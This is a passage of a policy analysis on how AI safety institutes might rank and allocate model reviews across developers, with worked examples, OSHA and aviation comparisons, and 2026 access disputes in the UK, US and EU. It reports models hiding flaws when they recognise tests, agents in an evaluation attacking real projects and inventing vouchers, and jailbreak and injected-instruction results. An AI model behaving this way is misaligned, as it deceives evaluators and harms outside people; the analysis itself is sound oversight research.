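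In the three-developer example, a month of review cuts B's risk from 5% to 4.5%. If those are yearly risks, an experiment would need about 57,000 developer-years, half with a review and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a dozen developers, that would take more than 4,700 years. Even hospitals, which have thousands of patients with known outcomes, struggled to write a ventilator score that predicted survival.

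OSHA's conditions were also fairly stable. Johnson and colleagues got similar gains when they trained their models only on lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to later ones. AI changes much faster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) blames this pace for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks. A system can also become more dangerous after its review without any change to the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that people find new uses for a system and change their behaviour in response to it.

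### Estimates built from expert judgement

When there are too few outcomes to count, an institute has to rely on experts. Murray and colleagues split an attack into steps and use benchmarks to judge how much a model helps with each. Their types of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations, too many to study them all, so they keep a small representative set.

For each scenario, they rank a few benchmark tasks by difficulty and ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one the model can reliably do. The experts then estimate how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how likely each stage of an attack would be to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack would do. For each quantity, they give a best guess, a low value, a high value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. They then discuss and revise their answers.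 Each simulation picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values.

For example, if 200 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs £100,000, the expected damage is £10 million a year. If the experts think a model would raise the attempts per gang to 15 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to £24 million, so the model adds £14 million. The simulations turn this single figure into a range.

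Putting numbers on a risk helps to set priorities, and Murray and colleagues point out that it also makes mistakes easier to notice. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise follows, someone should revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to refute.

To test whether reviewers notice bad numbers, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert, and spotting a false number is easier than producing a correct one.

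The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared estimates from nine human experts with those from AI models simulating experts, for one scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the models' estimate. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

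A tenfold disagreement doesn't necessarily make a ranking unreliable, because the order stays the same if one panel overestimates every developer's risk by the same factor. An institute should therefore use the same panel for all developers. If people scored B and simulated experts scored C, the difference could mostly reflect who did the scoring. A single scenario can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, but they judge levels of ability, so the institute can reuse their answers for any model that takes the same benchmark.

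### What a regulator gains from ranking reports

Regulators also have to choose which reports of AI problems to investigate. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator that receives about 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised volunteers and 5 from experts, and can handle half the work.

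They tried four policies: taking reports in order of arrival, picking them at random, ranking them by priority, and ranking them by priority while covering many types of risk. The priority score rises with the potential damage and how easily people could run into the problem. The last column of the table shows average damage divided by average effort, because the reports with the highest priority took longer to handle.

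| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average effort per report | Damage per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority and diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

In Cebrian and colleagues' simulation, ranking reports by priority addresses more than twice as much potential damage as taking them in order, for the same effort. Covering many types of risk reduces that gain very little. However, the simulated regulator is given the damage each report involves, so the results show the value of good estimates but don't test whether anyone can make them. Cebrian and colleagues also tried their method on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content, but they used an automated toxicity score as a stand-in for damage.

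In another version, people reported more when the regulator handled a large share of their group's reports and less when it handled a small share. Ranking by priority then led experts to report more, and users and volunteers to report less. Security problems became rarer, while problems with content moderation and user experience returned. Cebrian and colleagues built this reaction into their equations, so it isn't evidence that real users would stop reporting. If they did, the regulator would lose reports from the people most likely to notice problems missing from its scores.

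### Disasters that outweigh everything else

A very unlikely disaster can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose C's model could also cause a catastrophe of 1,000,000 units, a thousand times the harm in the original example, and a month of review would remove a fifth of that risk too. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, C's first month prevents 6 units instead of 4, and C gets two of the three months. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the first month prevents 24 units and C gets all three. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten.

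Estimates of benefit also depend on how experts describe their uncertainty. Suppose an attack does £1 million of damage in nine years out of ten and £91 million in the tenth. The average is £10 million, but an expert who gives a narrow range around the typical year will put it near £1 million. Something similar happened in the companion study, where AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those estimated for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. In the same way, an institute could reserve some reviewer time for catastrophic risks and allocate the rest by ranking ordinary harm. It would still have to decide how much to reserve, but a small change in one tiny probability would no longer lead it to reassign every reviewer.

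### Models that recognise tests

The second *International AI Safety Report* warned in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Vadlamani and colleagues compare gaming benchmarks to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, whereas an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

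Suppose A's model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a test catches 90% of such flaws. If the model passes, the chance that it has the flaw falls to 1.1%. But if half of all flawed models recognise the test and hide the flaw, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to 5.8%. If a month of review removes a tenth of the remaining risk, A's first month would prevent 5.8 units of expected harm instead of 1.1, which puts A ahead of B.

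More capable models are probably better at recognising tests and so at hiding flaws, which means the most advanced developers could look safer than they are. If every model hid flaws equally well, the ranking might not change. Testers may underestimate a model because it holds back or because they don't try hard enough. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this to matter more than any other number in a risk model. It would affect the estimate for every scenario.

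### Developers that shape the evidence

OSHA's rankings relied on employers' own injury reports. Workplaces just above the cut-off for a list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it, so employers had a reason to leave injuries out. Johnson and colleagues looked for a suspicious cluster of workplaces just below the cut-offs and found none. OSHA compared a random sample of reports with the employers' logs and imposed large fines for errors. It also changed most cut-offs every year, which made them hard to predict.

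This doesn't rule out under-reporting in general. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that ranking by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. AI developers have more control over the evidence than these employers did, and there are so few developers that each could probably guess how a disclosure would affect its rank.

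Some may hide flaws to avoid a review, while others may exaggerate them, or leave easy repairs undone, to get free testing.

Aviation deals with the first problem by making it safe to report mistakes. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report incidents in confidence to NASA, which can't punish them and removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify.

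An AI institute could copy the separation between the body that collects reports and the body that imposes penalties. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because a report with the name removed may still identify one developer among twelve, even though it would not identify one pilot among thousands. The institute also needs to know which developer has a problem to send help. It could use confidential reports to improve its estimates for the whole industry, such as how often a type of safeguard fails. It could then base each developer's rank on evidence that the institute's own staff have checked.

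### How far an estimate has to move

In the three-developer example, the first months at A, B and C are worth 1, 5 and 4 units, and each further month at the same developer is worth half as much as the one before. The institute spends two months at B and one at C. The table shows how much one estimate has to change, with the others fixed, to alter this allocation.

| Estimate | Change in the value of the first month | New allocation |
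|---|---|---|
| B | Falls by more than 20%, to below 4 | Two months at C, one at B |
| C | Rises by more than 25%, to above 5 | Two months at C, one at B |
| A | Rises to more than 2.5 times its value | One month each |
| C | Falls by more than 69%, to below 1.25 | Three months at B |
| B | Rises to more than 3.2 times its value | Three months at B |

The top of the ranking is therefore fragile, since few people would claim to know a developer's risk to within 20%. But mistakes there have little effect on the harm prevented. If B's first month is really worth 3.9 units and the institute keeps its original plan, it prevents 9.85 units of harm instead of 9.9. Badly underestimating a developer at the bottom matters much more. If A's first month is really worth 10 units, the original plan prevents 11.5 units, while the best plan would prevent 20.

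### Using the budget to improve the ranking

Ranges would make it clearer which differences the institute should act on. Suppose each of the five terms in the formula for expected benefit has a 90% chance of lying between half and twice its estimate, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The product could then be almost five times too high or too low. B's first month would have an 89% chance of being worth more than A's, but only a 57% chance of being worth more than C's. The institute can reasonably rank A last, but it should treat B and C as nearly tied.

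The institute could draw lots between near-equals, as OSHA's software did. In the example, B and C each get a month anyway, and choosing between them at random for the third month lowers the total by an average of 0.25 units, or about 2%, but lets the institute start collecting fair comparisons. There are too few developers for this to work quickly, but the institute could also randomise which individual safeguards get a second team of testers and count the flaws the developer then fixes.

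A short test of A can also be worth the time. Suppose A's estimated risk of 1% is really an average, with one chance in ten that the risk is 10% and otherwise practically none. If a week of testing would show which is true, taking that week from B's second month raises the expected total from 11.5 units to about 11.8, because the institute gains much more if A is dangerous than it loses if A is safe. But if the test would catch only 45% of dangerous models, as in the earlier example, the expected total falls to 11.3. An institute that wants to gather information first should therefore make sure that its tests work. Even with a perfect test, it would be a waste to spend a week finding out whether B's first month is worth 3.9 units or 5.

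Guaranteeing every developer a week would also protect against bad estimates, but with a dozen developers it would take up the whole three months. Random checks take less time, and OSHA combines them with targeted ones. Its current programme can select workplaces with unusually low injury rates (Claims Journal, 2025) and a random sample of those that failed to submit their figures (Fisher Phillips, *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*).

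Such checks should also cover developers that the institute doesn't yet rank. The Department of Labor OIG (2012), the department's internal watchdog, found that 26% of worksites with reported severe injuries or illnesses fell outside OSHA's targeting programme because of their size, location or industry. A small AI developer without a safety framework could be just as easy to overlook.

The penalty for hiding a problem has to be larger when checks are rarer. Suppose the institute charges £1 million for a month of review, and a developer could avoid two months of review, saving £2 million, by hiding its flaws. If the institute visits one of twelve developers at random each quarter, each developer has a 29% chance of a visit within a year. Even if inspectors found the hidden flaws on every visit, the penalty would have to exceed about £7 million to make hiding them unprofitable.

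It's less clear that the threat of an inspection makes anyone safer. Workplaces just above OSHA's cut-offs but not selected for inspection had no fewer injuries the next year than those just below. But OSHA didn't tell employers they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so many may not have known they were more likely to be inspected. An AI institute might have more effect if it announced in advance that it would make random checks.

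## Whether allocators can reach the developers they would rank first

An institute that wants to check developers at random, or start with the riskiest one, first needs access to their models. In the UK, it needs the developer's permission. The US government calls its testing voluntary but has put heavy pressure on companies, and the European Union's powers took effect only in August 2026. So public testers can't simply work down a list ranked by expected benefit.

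### Testing by permission in the UK

In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. That is a reasonable first guess at where the danger is, but AISI can't make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

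AISI gets much more access through developers' goodwill than a paying customer would. In 2025 AISI thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It can also test some models with their anti-hacking filters switched off.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. AISI had tested every previous Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the US had access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*,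 the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an official said the aim was to secure US systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

It's still unclear how much AISI missed. Its director has confirmed only one model that AISI didn't get, Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks before anyone reported the request. The request may explain the refusal, but neither company has said so. AISI did test another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

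On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't name all the models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about that.

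### The pause in the riskiest tests

AISI had also lost some of its capacity by then. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and found no evidence that their actions caused harm.

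AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluation work. During the pause, several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls and on monitoring that can catch an agent during a test. Anthropic had its own incidents and stopped external cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks. It announced on 31 August that this testing had resumed, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

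The pause covered both September launches, so even with full access, AISI couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 when they came out.

One developer's refusal to take part can reduce the institute's benefit more than losing a third of its reviewers' time. In the three-developer example, a pause that takes away one of the institute's three months lowers the harm it prevents from 11.5 units to 9. If the institute keeps all three months but B, the careless developer, refuses to take part, it prevents only 7 units.

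### Voluntary review and export controls in the US

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order promising a "voluntary process" through which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said this wouldn't become a licensing regime. But later that month, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* observed that working with the government no longer seemed very voluntary.

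In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which then withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a few weeks. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, OpenAI agreed to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company didn't want this arrangement to become long-term. But a White House official told Quartz (2026) that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

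On 4 August several companies went to Washington to review a draft of the testing framework, which the White House planned to keep secret, according to Fortune (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the reviews will cover only closed models, whose developers keep control of them. This excludes open-weight models, for which early review matters most because nobody can recall them after release. C, the open-weight company in the example, would get no review.

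On Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of penalties, the US government has a voluntary request at the bottom, an export ban near the top, and very little in between. Anthropic responded quickly to the ban, but officials don't seem to have based it on the kind of estimate needed to rank developers by benefit. Transformer reported that the US testing centre played only a peripheral part in the decisions about Anthropic and GPT-5.6, and that neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to it.

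Outsiders also can't easily check whether those decisions were sensible. In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

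### What the EU can demand

The EU has more intermediate powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

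The AI Act, the law behind these powers, places its strictest safety duties on models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission can add models below that threshold to the category, and developers can argue that a model above it should be excluded.

Training compute is easier to measure than danger, and a developer can't lower it after training. But a compute threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, not which of them to examine first. A and B could both be far above the threshold even though B is five times as risky. If C's model is below it, C avoids those duties unless the Commission designates the model, even though the first month of reviewing C is worth four times as much as the first month of reviewing A.

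Before August the Commission depended on offers of access, much as AISI does. In May OpenAI offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about an earlier Mythos model had produced nothing, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

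The EU AI Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer about their models' hacking incidents, because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays this from Euronews, adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. If it doesn't, the EU's powers may not cover some of the risks that arise before a model goes on sale.

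The AI Office also needs staff to use its powers. Just before those powers took effect, the EU announced that it had added 38 people to the office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. That is about one new person for each company that received a request about training data, and the office has other work to do. If a request doesn't produce enough information, the office can evaluate the model itself, which takes much more labour. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for this, but they would come from the same small pool of evaluators that others want to hire.

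### Testing models that anyone can download

Evaluators don't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. In 2025 the US centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

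The centre chose DeepSeek because a government plan told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to declare that American AI dominates. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, which is possible where they used public benchmarks. DeepSeek may still have been a good choice, since a model with weak safeguards and many users could well rank high by expected benefit.

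In July 2026 AISI and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. It was the best open-weight model at hacking so far, though well behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates from two kinds of test that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it involves fewer tests. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it didn't try to maximise their performance.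 A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

Testers usually reach these models too late to prevent the release, so most of the benefit comes from warning the people who defend computer systems.

Tests of closed models provide an earlier warning. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will match Mythos 5.1's 1 September capabilities at some point from January to April 2027, though AISI cautions that it can't predict whether they will keep up with the latest jumps. When a developer withholds a closed model from testing, defenders may also lose several months' notice of what criminals will soon be able to download.

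### Refusal as an exemption

When access is voluntary, a developer such as B can exempt itself by refusing. The public then loses as much as if the institute had excluded B as a punishment, so moving B to the bottom of the list for refusing would change nothing.

Cooperation can also damage a developer's reputation. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, the model attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By late October AISI had published no such evaluation of Mythos 5.1. A customer comparing the two could easily conclude that Astra was more dangerous, although the comparison would show only that testers had examined Astra. AISI could reduce this unfairness by publishing a list of the models it asked for and didn't get.

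A developer's refusal can also be evidence of danger. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and that careless ones refuse 40% of the time and careful ones 10%. A developer that refuses then has an 80% chance of being careless, up from 50%. But if a government tells every developer to refuse, and they all obey, the chance stays at 50%. An allocator should therefore find out who made the decision before it becomes more suspicious of models like Mythos 5.1.

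### Whether to move on, test from outside or compel

The table shows the institute's options for dealing with B in the three-developer example. It assumes that testing B's public version without B's help is worth half as much as a full review, and that forcing B to cooperate takes a month of the institute's time.

| Response to B | How the institute uses its months | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
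| B agrees to a review | B, C, B | 11.5 |
| B refuses and the institute moves on | C, C, then A or C | 7 |
| B refuses and the institute tests its public version | C, B, C | 8.5 |
| The institute compels B and succeeds | One month of legal work, then B, C | 9 |
| The institute tries to compel B, fails and moves on | One month of legal work, then C, C | 6 |

If outside testing is impossible, compulsion is worth attempting when it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If outside testing is possible, the institute can fall back on it after losing, but compulsion needs an 80% chance of success to be worthwhile. This calculation covers only the first three months. A legal victory would probably also give the institute access to B's next model, so a 50% chance could be enough.

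When developers consider a model too dangerous to sell widely, outsiders can't test it without their permission. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, for example, so AISI couldn't have bought access as an ordinary customer. If a government wants to limit compulsory testing to a few cases, such models are the obvious choice.

Someone who ranks purely by expected benefit would choose whichever row prevents the most harm, and would treat B's refusal only as evidence about how much harm each row would prevent.

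People who want to hold developers responsible have a stronger case here than usual, since refusing free testing is what Savulescu's "golden opportunity" was meant to reveal. But they would have to penalise B by taking away something it wants, such as cheap public compute, and they would have to ask whether B had a realistic choice. The government that reportedly asked Anthropic to withhold its models had used export controls against the company three months earlier. A company in that position has a much better excuse than one that keeps testers out to protect its launch date.

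Those who reject responsibility criteria would keep offering B help however often it refused, but they need not accept the refusal. Doctors let a competent adult turn down an operation because the patient bears most of the consequences, but a health authority can isolate someone with a dangerous infection without blaming them for catching it. A developer that refuses testing is closer to the person with the infection.

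The view that the riskiest developers should be examined first, at their own expense, gives the firmest answer. It implies that inspectors should examine B sooner because it refused, and that B should pay for the legal work as well as the review. This view also depends most on powers that the UK lacks and the EU has barely begun to use. AISI could make requests and publish refusals, but anything stronger would need an act of Parliament.

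Even a strong law mainly affects developers that want to sell in the country that passed it. If the US government told a company to withhold a model that the European Commission demanded, the company might keep the model out of the EU altogether. Europeans would lose the product and the Commission would have less leverage over the company, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model against Europeans. An open-weight developer with no European business has even less to lose by ignoring the AI Office, because people in Europe can download its model anyway.
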